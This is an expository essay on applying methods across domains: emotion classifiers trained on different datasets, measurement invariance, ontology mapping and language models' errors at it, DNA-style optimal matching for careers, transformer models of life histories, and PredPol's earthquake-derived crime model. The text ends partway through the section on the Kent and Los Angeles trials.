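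Some schemes sort the same items by different criteria. If one sorts animals into mammals and birds and another sorts them into carnivores and herbivores, no rule converts one set of labels into the other. A category in one scheme can also be missing from another. GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, has a category for nervousness. People labelling texts with a scheme of eight emotions that lacks this category must put a nervous comment under fear or some other heading, or leave it unlabelled.

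Finally, the same word can refer to different things. A "mitre" is a bishop's hat in one scheme and a woodworking joint in another. The difference is harder to spot when the meanings are closer. In *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, Rovai (2026) aligned two British data standards, one for defence and security information and one for the built environment. In the defence standard, an "Event" lasts for some time and has participants, as an arrest does. In the other standard, an "event" is an instant with no participants, and the counterpart of the defence "Event" is called "activity". LogMap, an established matching program, paired the two events because of their names. Taken literally, its links imply that every activity in the second standard is instantaneous.

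### Five emotions in three datasets

Researchers use emotion classifiers to measure emotions in text, for example to track fear during a pandemic. They usually train the classifier on one public dataset and apply it to texts from another source. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) tested whether the choice of dataset matters, using three that all have labels for anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. GoEmotions contains about 54,000 Reddit comments, XED about 27,000 lines of English film subtitles, and BRIGHTER about 5,600 English social-media posts.

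The researchers trained one language model with three output stages, one for each dataset. The resulting classifiers process the same texts through the same network, and differ only because they learned from different texts and annotations. On 2,765 BRIGHTER posts, the BRIGHTER classifier labelled 70.8 per cent as fearful and the GoEmotions classifier labelled 7.6 per cent, about a ninefold difference. But the two ranked the posts in nearly the same order from least to most fearful, with a rank correlation of 0.897, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The choice of classifier therefore matters much more for estimating how many posts are fearful than for finding the most fearful ones.

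GoEmotions' separate category for nervousness explains little of the gap between the two classifiers' fear probabilities. Combining the nervousness and fear scores only reduced the average gap from 0.517 to 0.507. Differences in how common the fear label was in the training data explain much more.

For surprise, the order itself changes. The XED and BRIGHTER classifiers' rankings of the same posts had a correlation of only 0.329.

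### Four levels of equivalence

Öhman and Koufakou distinguish four relationships between classifiers that share a label. In the table below, p_A and p_B are the probabilities that classifiers A and B assign to the same text, and ℓ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds. The third column gives invented scores from B for three texts that A scores at 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30.

| Relationship | Definition | B's scores | What repairs it |
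|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | ℓ(p_B) = ℓ(p_A) + b | 0.29, 0.69, 0.90 | One number, from base rates or a few labelled texts |
| Affine | ℓ(p_B) = a ℓ(p_A) + b, with a > 0 | 0.02, 0.40, 0.91 | Two numbers, fitted to labelled texts (Platt scaling) |
| Monotonic | p_B = g(p_A), where g always increases | 0.05, 0.06, 0.95 | A flexible rising curve, fitted to labelled texts (isotonic regression) |
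| Different ordering | No increasing g fits | 0.60, 0.20, 0.40 | New annotations and retraining |

A constant shift multiplies the odds for every text by the same factor, as you would expect if the training sets differed only in how common the label was. If 5 per cent of A's training texts carried the label and 50 per cent of B's did, the odds would be 1 to 19 and 1 to 1, so the factor would be 19 and b about 2.9. An affine relationship can also stretch or compress the scale, and a monotonic one can bend it in any way that keeps the texts in the same order.

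Recalibration replaces each score with a new one that depends only on the old score. All the standard methods use an increasing function, so a text that scored above another can't end up below it. A function that sometimes decreased could reorder texts, but it would still give any two texts with the same old score the same new score. If B's annotators would call one of those texts surprised and the other not, the score no longer contains the information that separates them.

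To measure how much each repair helps, the researchers trained a separate model on each dataset and tested it on the other two, which gave 30 transfers across the five labels. The borrowed models' Brier error was on average 0.112 higher than that of models trained on the target dataset. A shift calculated from the training sets' base rates alone halved this excess to 0.055. Fitting the shift to labelled target texts reduced it to 0.031, Platt scaling to 0.029 and isotonic regression to 0.023, so most of the repairable error was a constant shift.

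One automatic method, which estimates the new base rate from unlabelled target texts, made results slightly worse. It assumes label shift, which requires texts that express a given emotion to look the same in both datasets, and film subtitles and Reddit comments probably don't. A small labelled sample was safer, and about 50 texts were nearly enough when XED was the target. For GoEmotions' rarer emotions, small random samples often contained no positive examples.

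### What recalibration leaves behind

A classifier's *discrimination* is its ability to score texts that express an emotion above texts that don't. In total, the borrowed models lost 55 per cent of the discrimination that models trained on the target dataset had, and for surprise they lost 82 per cent. Lost discrimination made up only about a fifth of the excess error (0.024 out of 0.112), but recalibration can't recover it.

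Agreement between the two classifiers predicted this loss poorly. Their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.70 in 23 of the 30 comparisons, but in 15 of those 23 the borrowed model lost at least half of its discrimination. A borrowed classifier can therefore agree closely with the other classifier and still miss much of what the target's annotators marked.

The XED and BRIGHTER classifiers disagree systematically about surprise. The post "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" ranked near the 77th percentile for surprise under the XED classifier and near the 5th under BRIGHTER's. The BRIGHTER classifier placed 103 posts in its top quarter that the XED classifier placed in its bottom quarter. BRIGHTER's annotators had marked 64 per cent of these as surprised, compared with 29 per cent of all posts. They had marked only one of the 28 posts where the classifiers disagreed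 the other way round. This shows that the XED classifier misses what BRIGHTER's annotators meant by surprise, though not that their meaning is the correct one.

The choice of training dataset can also reverse a conclusion. The researchers applied all three classifiers to two collections of tweets, from 2016 and 2017, that were not in any of the training sets. They converted the scores to percentile ranks to remove differences in scale. The BRIGHTER classifier found more surprise in the 2016 tweets, by an average of 2.4 percentile points, while the XED classifier found more in the 2017 tweets, by 1.5 points. Both confidence intervals excluded zero.

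These differences are small, and the intervals aren't adjusted for the number of comparisons the researchers made. The reversal also appeared only in the ranks, since the raw averages leaned slightly towards 2016 under all three classifiers. The tweets' human labels showed no clear difference between the years, so they can't settle which classifier was right. Comparisons among the three original datasets give stronger evidence that the choice of classifier matters, because the direction of the difference depended on the classifier in 8 of 15 cases. Converting to ranks removed five of those eight reversals.

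The study covers only three English datasets and one type of network. It also can't separate a difference in what annotators meant by "surprise" from a difference between film dialogue and social-media posts, because each classifier learned from the labels and the text together.

### The same problem in psychological testing

Psychologists have long had to ask whether a test measures the same thing in different groups of people. A test has *measurement invariance* if two people with the same underlying ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. The groups' average scores may still differ, as long as the difference comes from ability. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, use a standard model of a test score y:

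y = τ + λη + ε

Here η is the ability, and the *loading* λ is how much the score rises per unit of ability. The *intercept* τ is the expected score when η is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the score. For a yes-or-no question, the intercept is replaced by a threshold, which is how much ability a person needs before a correct answer becomes likely.

Researchers check invariance in stages. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of the European Social Survey, explains that the weakest requirement is that the same items measure the same trait in every group. If the loadings are also equal, researchers can compare how the trait relates to other variables across groups. They can compare the groups' averages only if the intercepts are equal too.

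Suppose a mathematics test has long written questions, and the expected score for a child with mathematical ability η is 10 + 2η for native speakers and 7 + 2η for recent immigrants. The loadings are equal, so the test ranks the children within each group correctly. But a native speaker with an ability of 5 scores 20, and an immigrant child with an ability of 6 scores 19. A school that admits the highest scorers from the combined list will choose the native speaker over the immigrant child, who is better at mathematics.

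The example also shows that a constant shift can do harm when it applies to only one group, because it changes how people in different groups rank against each other. In the emotion study, each classifier scored all the texts on one scale, so a constant shift left their order intact. Öhman and Koufakou note the parallel with psychometrics but make no formal claim about invariance, since they compared classifiers' outputs and did not model an underlying emotion.

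Psychologists have often skipped the test of intercepts. Wicherts and Dolan cite a survey of 110 invariance studies published in 2005, of which only 27 tested whether intercepts were equal. They also re-examined a study of the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children. The original researchers had compared majority children with the children of immigrants from Turkey, Morocco and former Dutch colonies, found equal loadings and concluded that there was little bias. When Wicherts and Dolan took the intercepts into account, they found that the bias was quite severe.

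### How a proxy stops working

The mathematics test is a proxy for mathematical ability. Suppose the score is the sum of two independent quantities, mathematical ability M and language ability L, with no other source of variation. The correlation between the score and M is then

σ_M / √(σ_M² + σ_L²)

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much each ability varies from child to child. Set σ_M to 1. In a school where nearly every child speaks the language fluently, σ_L might be 0.2, which gives a correlation of 0.98. In a school with many recent immigrants, σ_L might be 1, and the correlation falls to 0.71. The test paper is the same in both schools, and so is the rule that produces the score. It was a good proxy in the first school because the other thing it measures hardly varied there.

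Even a large validation study in the source domain can't reveal this weakness. Testing for it requires asking what else affects the recorded quantity and whether that varies more in the target domain, then using a second measure there, such as a mathematics test with few words. The same reasoning applies to crime reports, which track crime only where people's readiness to report it is fairly constant. It also applies to risk scores that prison services use on Indigenous prisoners without checking that the scores measure the same thing for them as for other prisoners.

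Labels in training data are often proxies as well. In collections of recorded baby cries, "hungry" usually means that a caregiver inferred hunger from the circumstances. Wu (2026), in *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, compared four public collections and found 349 groups of identical recordings with conflicting labels. In 292 of them, the conflict was over whether the baby was hungry. Some of these conflicts may come from people repackaging and renaming files rather than from caregivers disagreeing.

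### How much explicit mapping helps

One remedy is to record how each category in one scheme relates to the categories in the other. W3C's *SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Reference* (2009), a web standard, provides separate terms for exact, close, broader, narrower and related matches. According to Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates*, for example, a program may merge two entries if they match exactly but not if they are only close.

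Wu tested such a mapping, which assigned each label in the four cry collections to one of five needs, such as hunger or sleepiness, or excluded it. "Burping", for instance, became a need for soothing. Models trained on the combined collections did best with the mapped labels in all four settings. Merging the collections without the mapping lowered F1 by up to 37 points. F1 is a score out of 100 that rises as a classifier finds more of the true cases and raises fewer false alarms.

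The experiment shows that a mapping can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that Wu's mapping is right. Wu wrote the rules without a second annotator and did not try alternatives. The experiment also did not include a version that only standardised the labels' wording, so some of the gain may come from the standardised wording. The settings were simple, with two classes that the collections shared. A mapping also can't restore distinctions that the original annotators never recorded, as the Cardiff records show.

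A mapping can also introduce errors. Rovai started with 13 links that an expert had marked as close matches between the two British standards, and treated them as exact. The merged scheme passed the usual check, which tests only whether the statements can all be true together. But they could all be true only if 100 categories in the defence standard, including "Witness" and "ArrestingOfficer", had no members. A single link caused this by connecting to a category in the other standard that was already self-contradictory. Pointing that link to a broader category instead removed all 100 failures.

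Rovai's method keeps the expert's links but uses a logic program to test each one in both directions. The built-environment standard counts activities as "individuals", while the defence standard separates events from entities. Every defence "Entity" can therefore be an "individual", but treating every "individual" as an "Entity" would wrongly make every arrest an entity. The final mapping contains full equivalences where both directions pass the test and one-way links elsewhere. The program checks only for contradictions, so a false link that contradicts nothing would pass.

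### What language models get wrong

Language models can draft these mappings quickly, and they do better than a simple comparison of words. In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction*, Hayouni, Samuel and Algergawy (2026) had GPT-4o propose relationships, such as "requires" or "enables", between concepts from 33 scientific schemes. Experts accepted 80 per cent of the 429 they checked. Similarity scores were no better than chance at separating good links from bad, but the researchers had already filtered the candidates for similarity, which limited what the scores could distinguish. The task excluded equivalent categories, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model can tell when two categories are the same.

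Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMap*, tested that ability on three pairs of medical schemes and one pair about food. They left the equivalent in the target scheme for some categories and deleted it for others, which made the next broader category the correct answer. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1-mini found the equivalent in 94 to 98 per cent of medical cases where one existed. When the equivalent had been deleted, the model gave the right broader category in only 3 to 36 per cent of cases. Adding broader categories to the list of candidates raised this to between 18 and 43 per cent. The researchers' own system, which searches upwards through the target scheme step by step, reached 35 to 51 per cent. The scoring was strict, since only the nearest broader category counted.

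When language models match labels, most of their mistakes are plausible. *OAEI-LLM-T* (Qiang, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) collects errors that ten language models made on standard matching tasks. A model that has to match the "chair" of a conference might choose a piece of furniture, which a reviewer would catch at once. It might also choose the chair of a single session, which is too narrow but easy to overlook. On a task that matched human and mouse anatomy, few of the wrong matches were unrelated to the right answer, and most were too narrow or open to dispute. GPT-4o sorted the errors into types, so these proportions depend on its judgement. The researchers also note that the official answers can be faulty.

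The two British standards produced the same pattern. Rovai asked two versions of an open language model for the counterpart of "Event" in the defence standard, and both wrongly chose "event" in the other standard. One version had extra training on the defence standard, which did not help. The test had only 12 questions, too few to estimate an error rate. All these studies also used small models or models from 2024 and 2025, so the best current ones may do better. But the errors occur where a borrower most needs help, on categories that share a name but not a meaning and on those with no counterpart.

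## DNA alignment applied to careers and life histories

A borrowed method can also perform an operation that has no counterpart in the target domain, even if every category keeps its meaning there. One long-debated example is *optimal matching*, which measures how different two sequences are by how much editing it takes to turn one into the other. Biologists use it to align DNA and amino acid sequences. The National Academies' *Calculating the Secrets of Life* (1995) explains that such an alignment can represent the fewest mutations that might have turned one sequence into the other. Sociologists use the same procedure to compare careers, written as strings of states with one letter for each month or year. DNA can gain or lose a letter when a cell copies it, but no event in a person's life inserts an extra year into the middle of a career.

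### Editing one career into another

The method can edit a sequence by inserting an element, deleting one, or substituting one for another. Each edit is assigned a number called its cost, and the distance between two sequences is the lowest total cost of making them identical. Insertions and deletions share one cost, δ, because inserting an element into one sequence resolves the same mismatch as deleting it from the other. The cost of a substitution, σ(a, b), can depend on the two states. For example, a researcher might assign a low cost to swapping training for education and a high cost to swapping either for unemployment.

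Trying every combination of edits would take too long, so a program builds the answer from shorter pieces, a technique called dynamic programming. Let C(i, j) be the lowest cost of turning the first i letters of one sequence into the first j letters of the other. C(0, 0) is zero. The first row and column are multiples of δ, because the only way to turn i letters into none is to delete them all. Every other entry is the smallest of three numbers:

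C(i, j) = min { C(i−1, j−1) + σ(aᵢ, bⱼ), C(i−1, j) + δ, C(i, j−1) + δ }

The first option pairs the two current letters, which adds no penalty if they match. The second option deletes a letter from the first sequence, and the third inserts a letter from the second sequence.

Write E for a year in employment and U for a year of unemployment, and set δ to 1 and σ to 2. This table turns EUE, down the side, into UEU, along the top:

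| | (none) | U | E | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| U | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The distance is 2, the number in the bottom right corner. One way to reach this total is to delete the first E, keep the U and the E that follow, and add a U at the end.

Three hypothetical people have different work histories over six years. A alternates each year between employment (E) and unemployment (U), starting employed (EUEUEU). B also alternates, but starts unemployed (UEUEUE). C is employed for three years and then unemployed for three (EEEUUU).

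| Pair | Optimal matching (δ = 1, σ = 2) | Year by year, one point per mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 6 |
| A and C | 4 | 2 |
| B and C | 6 | 4 |

Under optimal matching, A's nearest neighbour is B, because deleting A's first year and adding a year of work at the end produces B's career. If the careers are compared year by year, A's nearest neighbour is C, because A and C differ only in the second and fifth years, while A and B are never in the same state in the same year.

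With δ fixed at 1, C is closer to A if a substitution costs less than 1, B is closer if it costs more, and the two are tied at exactly 1. The three careers provide no basis for choosing between a cost of 0.9 and 1.1. Once a substitution costs twice as much as a deletion, it is never needed, because deleting one letter and inserting another costs no more. The distance then depends only on the longest series of states that both careers contain in the same order, which is five letters for A and B and four for A and C.

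Real studies produce too many distances to read one by one. Halpin (2008), in *Optimal Matching Analysis and Life Course Data*, compared the six-year work histories of 675 British mothers, which gives 227,475 pairs. Researchers usually pass the distances to a clustering program, which joins the closest careers first and keeps merging groups until it reaches the number of groups the researcher chose. The researcher then names the groups, for instance "continuous full-time work". In the example, the program would first join A to B under one cost rule and A to C under the other.

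### How the method reached sociology

Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, introduced optimal matching to his field in the 1980s. According to *Sequence analysis* (Liao, Bolano and colleagues, 2022), he wanted to study whole histories and objected to most regression models' assumption that the order of events does not affect the outcome. He obtained a preprint of a 1983 book that collected methods for comparing sequences from research on DNA, text editing and cryptography. In it he found the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, published in 1970 for comparing proteins, and he wrote software to run it on the new personal computers.

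Abbott and his co-authors applied the method to the careers of musicians in eighteenth-century Germany and to the order in which countries adopted welfare programmes. Others used it on careers at Lloyds Bank between 1890 and 1970. Researchers could use the method this way without believing that careers mutate, but they needed a new justification for its assumptions because it had moved to a new field.

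### The dispute of 2000

In 2000 the journal *Sociological Methods & Research* published an exchange about whether such a justification existed. In *Sequence Analysis and Optimal Matching Methods in Sociology*, Abbott and Tsay (2000) reviewed all the applications to social data they knew of and concluded that the method had produced interesting results in many areas, with career studies among the most promising.

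The sociologist Lawrence Wu (2000) disagreed in *Some Comments on "Sequence Analysis and Optimal Matching Methods in Sociology"*. In Halpin's account, Wu argued that alignment works in molecular biology at least partly because a substitution closely resembles a mutation at one site in a DNA sequence, and that the analogy with changes in a person's life is much weaker. Wu took a substitution to represent a move from one state to another, and many such moves make no sense. For example, a married person cannot become never-married. Losing a job is a different event from finding one, yet the method assigns the same penalty to replacing employment with unemployment as to the reverse.

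Levine (2000), in *But What Have You Done for Us Lately?*, complained that the method had achieved little. Its users had reported that changing the costs barely changed their results, and Levine saw this as a sign of weakness rather than the robustness they claimed. Lesnard (2014), in *Using Optimal Matching Analysis in Sociology*, combines the two critics' points into a dilemma: if the results depend heavily on the costs, the costs may be producing them, and if they don't, it is hard to see how the method could be valid.

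Abbott (2000), in *Reply to Levine and Wu*, denied that the edits in optimal matching represented biological processes. DNA also undergoes swaps and transpositions of longer stretches, which the method leaves out. He defended it as a way of "fishing for patterns". If the method is descriptive, different edit costs ought to produce roughly the same description.

This is a good answer to Levine for careers that closely resemble one another. As Lesnard points out, nearly identical sequences need very few edits, so they stay grouped together whatever the edit costs are. The costs do determine which group each unusual career joins, and they affect which groups merge.

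Halpin agrees with Wu that the method has to make sociological sense, but thinks Wu confused substitutions with transitions. A transition is a change over time within one life, whereas a substitution compares two lives at one point. A researcher who studies living with a partner might treat "never married" as closer to "divorced" than to "married" without implying that divorced people can become never-married. Halpin's argument answers the objection about impossible transitions, but it does less to justify insertions and deletions. Those edits can pair one person's third year with another person's fourth, and the researcher still has to explain why the two years are comparable.

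### Why the costs work in biology

Lesnard (2006), in *Optimal Matching and Social Sciences*, answers the critics by tracing the edits to computer science. Richard Hamming in 1950 and Vladimir Levenshtein in 1965 devised ways to measure the distance between sequences in their work on coding, which deals with messages sent over noisy channels. Hamming counted mismatches position by position, and Levenshtein added insertions and deletions. Biologists therefore also had to adapt a method from another field, and Lesnard argues that they succeeded because they used theory to set the costs.

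They begin with proteins that they know, or have good reason to think, are related by descent. From these they estimate how often amino acid a in one protein lines up with amino acid b in the other, and compare that with how often the pair would line up by chance:

p(a, b) / (q(a) q(b))

Here p(a, b) is the frequency of the pair, and q(a) and q(b) are the frequencies of each amino acid alone. If each makes up 5 per cent of positions, chance alone would pair them in 0.25 per cent of cases. If they line up in 1 per cent, the ratio is 4, which suggests that one often replaces the other in evolution, so the substitution should have a low cost. Biologists use evolutionary theory to choose the proteins, then calculate the substitution costs from the counts. Lesnard admits that they mostly set the costs of insertions and deletions by trial and error.

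Sociologists have no equivalent sample. Related proteins descend from a common ancestor, whether or not anyone has discovered it, but similar careers have no such ancestor, so sociologists can't estimate edit costs from a set of careers known to be related. Lesnard concedes this. It is a bigger obstacle than the one Wu identified, because it would remain even if every edit had a clear sociological meaning.

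### Costs from social timing

Lesnard's alternative draws on the sociology of time. Insertions and deletions preserve the events in a sequence but shift when they happened. Substitutions preserve the timing but replace one event with another. Timing matters in social life, since being unemployed during mass unemployment is a different experience from being unemployed when nearly everyone has work. When all the sequences have the same length and calendar, he therefore drops insertions and deletions altogether. He makes the cost of a substitution depend on how many people are moving between the two states at that moment:

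s_t(a, b) = 4 − [p_t(a→b) + p_t(b→a) + p_{t+1}(a→b) + p_{t+1}(b→a)]

The term p_t(a→b) is the share of people in state a at time t − 1 who are in state b at time t. The penalty for a mismatch between a and b is smaller when more people are switching between them.

In a French survey of how people spent their day, 22 per cent of the working population went from not working to working between 8:00 and 8:10, but only 3 per cent did so between 10:40 and 10:50. If two people's days differ at 8:00, one person may just have started ten minutes later, while a difference at 10:40 suggests another kind of working day. This has a modest effect on the cost of a mismatch, which would be about 3.56 at 8:00 and 3.94 at 10:40 if those percentages applied just before and just after each moment and hardly anyone stopped work.

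Lesnard used the method to sort French workdays from 1985–86 and 1998–99 into twelve types. The share of workdays shifted to the morning, afternoon, evening or night rose from 14.4 to 16.6 per cent. Night work, usually the only shifted schedule that researchers count, made up less than 2 per cent of workdays in both periods. Most types were fairly uniform, but the two containing fragmented and very short days were not.

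Frequent movement between two states does not show that they are alike. Halpin notes that people often move between unemployment and employment because they much prefer to have a job. Conversely, if a classification lists male and female nurses as separate occupations, nobody will move between them, and the formula will treat two nearly identical jobs as very different. The researcher also calculates the costs from the sequences being compared. Lesnard accepts that this is circular but considers it harmless when the aim is only to describe those sequences.

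### What comparisons of the measures found

Ordinary optimal matching treats each month as a separate item, although most careers consist of long spells. Let E stand for employment, U for unemployment and T for training. If all substitutions cost the same, EEEU is as far from EEUU as from EETU. But EEEU and EEUU differ only in when the job ended, while EETU contains a spell of training that EEEU lacks. Halpin tried to correct this by dividing the cost of each edit by the square root of the length of the spell it falls in. Removing a month from an 18-month job then costs a third as much as removing one from a two-month job.

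The correction made little difference to real careers. Its distances correlated with the ordinary ones at 0.98 for the British mothers and 0.92 for a set of school leavers. When Halpin sorted the mothers into eight groups by each method, 85.5 per cent fell into matching groups. The correlation was only 0.23 for simulated sequences that changed state about ten times in 40 periods. The choice of rule may therefore matter most in studies of insecure work, where people change state often, as A and B do.

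In *Three Narratives of Sequence Analysis*, Halpin (2013) compared a wider range of measures and withdrew his recommendation of the corrected one. The corrected measure's distances can break the *triangle inequality*, the rule that a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one, and standard clustering methods rely on that rule. Most of the other measures gave groupings close to those from a simple position-by-position count, but the exceptions, which count the subsequences two careers share, gave quite different results. The differences a researcher assigned between states often mattered more than the choice of measure. Halpin also found little sign that the careers fell into natural groups.

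In 2016 Matthias Studer and Gilbert Ritschard reviewed which aspect of a career each measure responds to. According to Liao and colleagues' summary of the review, optimal matching responds mainly to duration (the total time spent in each state) and to some extent to the order of the states. Position-by-position comparison is best for timing, and several newer measures are best for order. They conclude that researchers should choose a measure to suit their question.

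The question has to come first because it determines which of the three careers count as similar. All three are identical in total duration, since each person worked for three years. A study of people who repeatedly lose and regain work should group A with B. If a recession struck in the fourth year, a study of the people it put out of work should group A with C, because both were out of work that year and B was not.

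With a suitable measure, optimal matching and its relatives are still useful for describing long, complicated histories and for finding patterns nobody thought to look for. They are poor evidence that distinct types of career exist, because clustering always produces a typology, even from data with no groups. They also don't explain why people change state. For that, Halpin recommends models of how likely a person is to leave a state at each moment, with sequence analysis as a complement.

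### Lives as sequences of tokens

Since 2023 researchers have also used transformers, a different tool for sequences, borrowed from language processing. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues built a transformer called life2vec from the Danish national registers for 2008 to 2015. They turned each record into a short "sentence" of *tokens*, the symbols the model takes as input. A month's pay, for example, becomes tokens for details such as the job, the industry and one of 100 income levels, and a hospital visit becomes tokens for the diagnosis and the type of admission. Each event also carries the person's age and the date. The researchers first trained the model to fill in hidden tokens and to recognise whether events were in the right order, and then to predict particular outcomes.

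Life2vec predicted whether people aged roughly 35 to 55 would die within four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, 11 per cent better than the baselines, which were actuarial life tables, logistic regression and two older kinds of neural network. It also predicted answers to four questions about extraversion and beat a recurrent neural network on all four, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers credit much of life2vec's versatility to the data, since the recurrent network could also extract some information about personality from it.

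Wu's objection mostly doesn't apply to this kind of model, because life2vec never edits one life into another. It hides a token and guesses it, and in a life history a hidden token corresponds to an event that nobody recorded. Researchers also don't have to set edit costs by hand, because the model learns which lives to treat as similar from the outcome it has to predict. Two people can therefore be alike in their risk of death and unlike in their chance of moving house. Having an outcome to predict also provides the test that optimal matching lacked. If the aim were to predict who will be unemployed in the seventh year, researchers could check whether A's future resembled B's or C's.

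Treating a life as a text predicted no better than treating it as a table in a large test reported in *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026). Teams of researchers used Dutch registers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years, with about four million people to train on. A fine-tuned life2vec and a fine-tuned large language model each reached an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect. The winner, an ensemble of decision trees, reached 0.59. A simple demographic baseline reached 0.19, so the registers contain a good deal of information.

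Chance doesn't fully explain the moderate scores. The researchers simulated conception and pregnancy and estimated that a perfectly informed model could score between 0.88 and 0.96 on the register data. Some of the missing information may be in people's plans to have children. In a separate survey, a model that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64, although children were more common in that sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. The Dutch test excluded health records, which life2vec had used in Denmark, so it doesn't overturn the result on deaths.

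Other studies have found an advantage for sequence models. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) converted the records of 6.9 million people into ordinary text, and several language models beat the baselines at predicting who would move house. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) generates artificial working lives and compares them with established causal findings in labour economics. This is a stricter test than predicting the next event, because a model can predict well and still respond wrongly when circumstances change.

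*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) adapted a language model with 24 billion parameters to the histories of about 65,000 people in a German household survey. Given part of a person's history, the model correctly predicted both the type of the next event and the person's age at that event in 35.3 per cent of cases. The best baseline, a decision-tree method called XGBoost, did so in 15.0 per cent. The gap was much smaller for the type of event alone (61.6 against 58.2 per cent), so most of the model's advantage was in predicting timing.

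Some of that accuracy comes from how the researchers coded the data. They assigned retirement at 67 to everyone with no record of retiring early, and they split each spell of employment or military service into a start and an end. A model can predict some events correctly by learning these conventions. The baselines could learn them too, so the coding distorts the comparison between models less than it distorts the absolute figures. Lesnard's point about optimal matching, that social scientists construct the events they study whereas biologists are given amino acids, applies equally to tokens.

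The same study uses Levenshtein's distance to score generated lives. When LifeSentence generated the rest of a person's life, the result needed about eight edits to match the real life, compared with 20 or more for the neural-network baselines. The meaning of these edits is clear because each one corrects a list of predictions. But a simple count gives a wrongly predicted death the same weight as a wrongly predicted change of job, so the problem of deciding how much each edit should count arises again. The study also reports other measures, including one for errors in timing.

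The Danish team borrowed the transformer's design for life2vec and trained it only on life records, whereas LifeSentence started from a model already trained on text. LifeSentence could work with data on far fewer people because the language model already contained associations between, say, an apprenticeship and a vocational certificate. The language model may also have contained stereotypes. When LifeSentence estimates incomes from life events, women's incomes fall after the birth of a child and men's keep rising, as they do in the survey. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear how far patterns such as the gender income gap come from the German data and how far from the text the model was trained on.

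## Earthquake models applied to crime

Police records depend partly on where officers patrol, whereas the Danish and Dutch registers record a birth or a death whether or not a model predicted it. If a model's forecasts direct the patrols, they also influence the data that developers later use to update and test the model. The best-known case is PredPol, an American program that forecast crime with equations from seismology.

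### One equation for aftershocks and burglaries

A *self-exciting point process* is a model of events that make further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use one to describe aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, set out the version behind PredPol. It divides a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and gives each box n a rate of crime at time t:

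λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σᵢ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the *background rate*, which stays constant over time. In seismology, it covers earthquakes caused by the slow movement of tectonic plates rather than by another recent earthquake. For burglary, it covers whatever makes a street a lasting target, such as houses that are easy to break into.

The sum adds a contribution from every past event in the box, where tᵢ is the time of event i. Each contribution starts at θω and fades at a speed set by ω. The contributions represent the way one event can lead to others, as when an earthquake shifts stress onto nearby faults and sets off aftershocks, or when a burglar comes back. θ is the average number of further events that each event sets off directly. As long as θ is below 1, every chain of events eventually dies out.

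Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. Just after a burglary, the rate triples to 0.03. It falls to about 0.017 after ten days and 0.011 after thirty. In the long run, a fifth of the box's burglaries are "aftershocks".

Nobody records which burglaries those are, so the program estimates the two parts together. It starts with guessed values and alternates between two steps, a method called expectation-maximisation. The first step divides the credit for each burglary between background and aftershock. A burglary that happens when the rate is 0.03, of which 0.01 is background, counts as one-third background and two-thirds aftershock. The second step recalculates the values from those credits. The new θ is the total aftershock credit divided by the number of burglaries, and the new background rate is a box's background credit divided by the number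 of days. The average delay between a burglary and its aftershocks gives ω. The program repeats both steps until the values settle. PredPol did this every morning with the previous 365 days of crime reports.

### What supports the analogy

Since the 1990s, criminologists in Britain and the United States have found that burglaries cluster on the same victims and their neighbours. Benbouzid recounts in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation* that burglars told researchers they went back to a house that had been easy to enter if they had left things behind. The clustering may occur because some places are permanently risky or because one burglary makes the next more likely, and the equation has a term for each explanation.

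The seismologist's formula also includes each earthquake's magnitude, which affects how many aftershocks follow. Burglaries have no obvious counterpart to magnitude, and the crime version leaves it out.

Benbouzid asked David Marsan, the French seismologist whose algorithm had inspired PredPol's developers, to run it on Chicago crime data that the developers had also used. In Marsan's best model, triggering accounted for 1.7 per cent of events, and he doubted the method would work better than a simple map of crime hotspots. The pattern of burglaries had also changed between 2014 and 2015. George Mohler, one of PredPol's founders, replied that the triggered share ranged from zero to half, depending on the city and type of crime. He suggested that Marsan's version, with more than 30 parameters, might be fitting noise, but he agreed a simpler model could sometimes be better.

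They also disagreed about what to do when the pattern changes. Mohler's team let the background rate vary over time. Marsan would have asked the Chicago police what had happened, since officers might have changed their habits or how they counted crimes. Marsan's question matters more for a borrowed model, because a more flexible background rate will fit a change in recording as easily as a change in crime.

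Marsan built his algorithm to study how one earthquake triggers another. He considers short-term earthquake predictions mostly disappointing. For example, seismologists expected an earthquake at Parkfield, California, in 1988, but it came in 2004. The police were therefore using the algorithm to make predictions, which Marsan had not used it to do for earthquakes.

### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

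Mohler and colleagues compared the algorithm with police analysts, the current practice it would have to beat. In Kent, England, they ran a silent trial for 58 days in early 2013. The algorithm and an analyst each chose 20 boxes per 12-hour shift in two districts, and no officer saw either set. The Kent analyst chose boxes mainly by where known offenders lived and spent time, while analysts in Los Angeles chose places where crimes had just happened.

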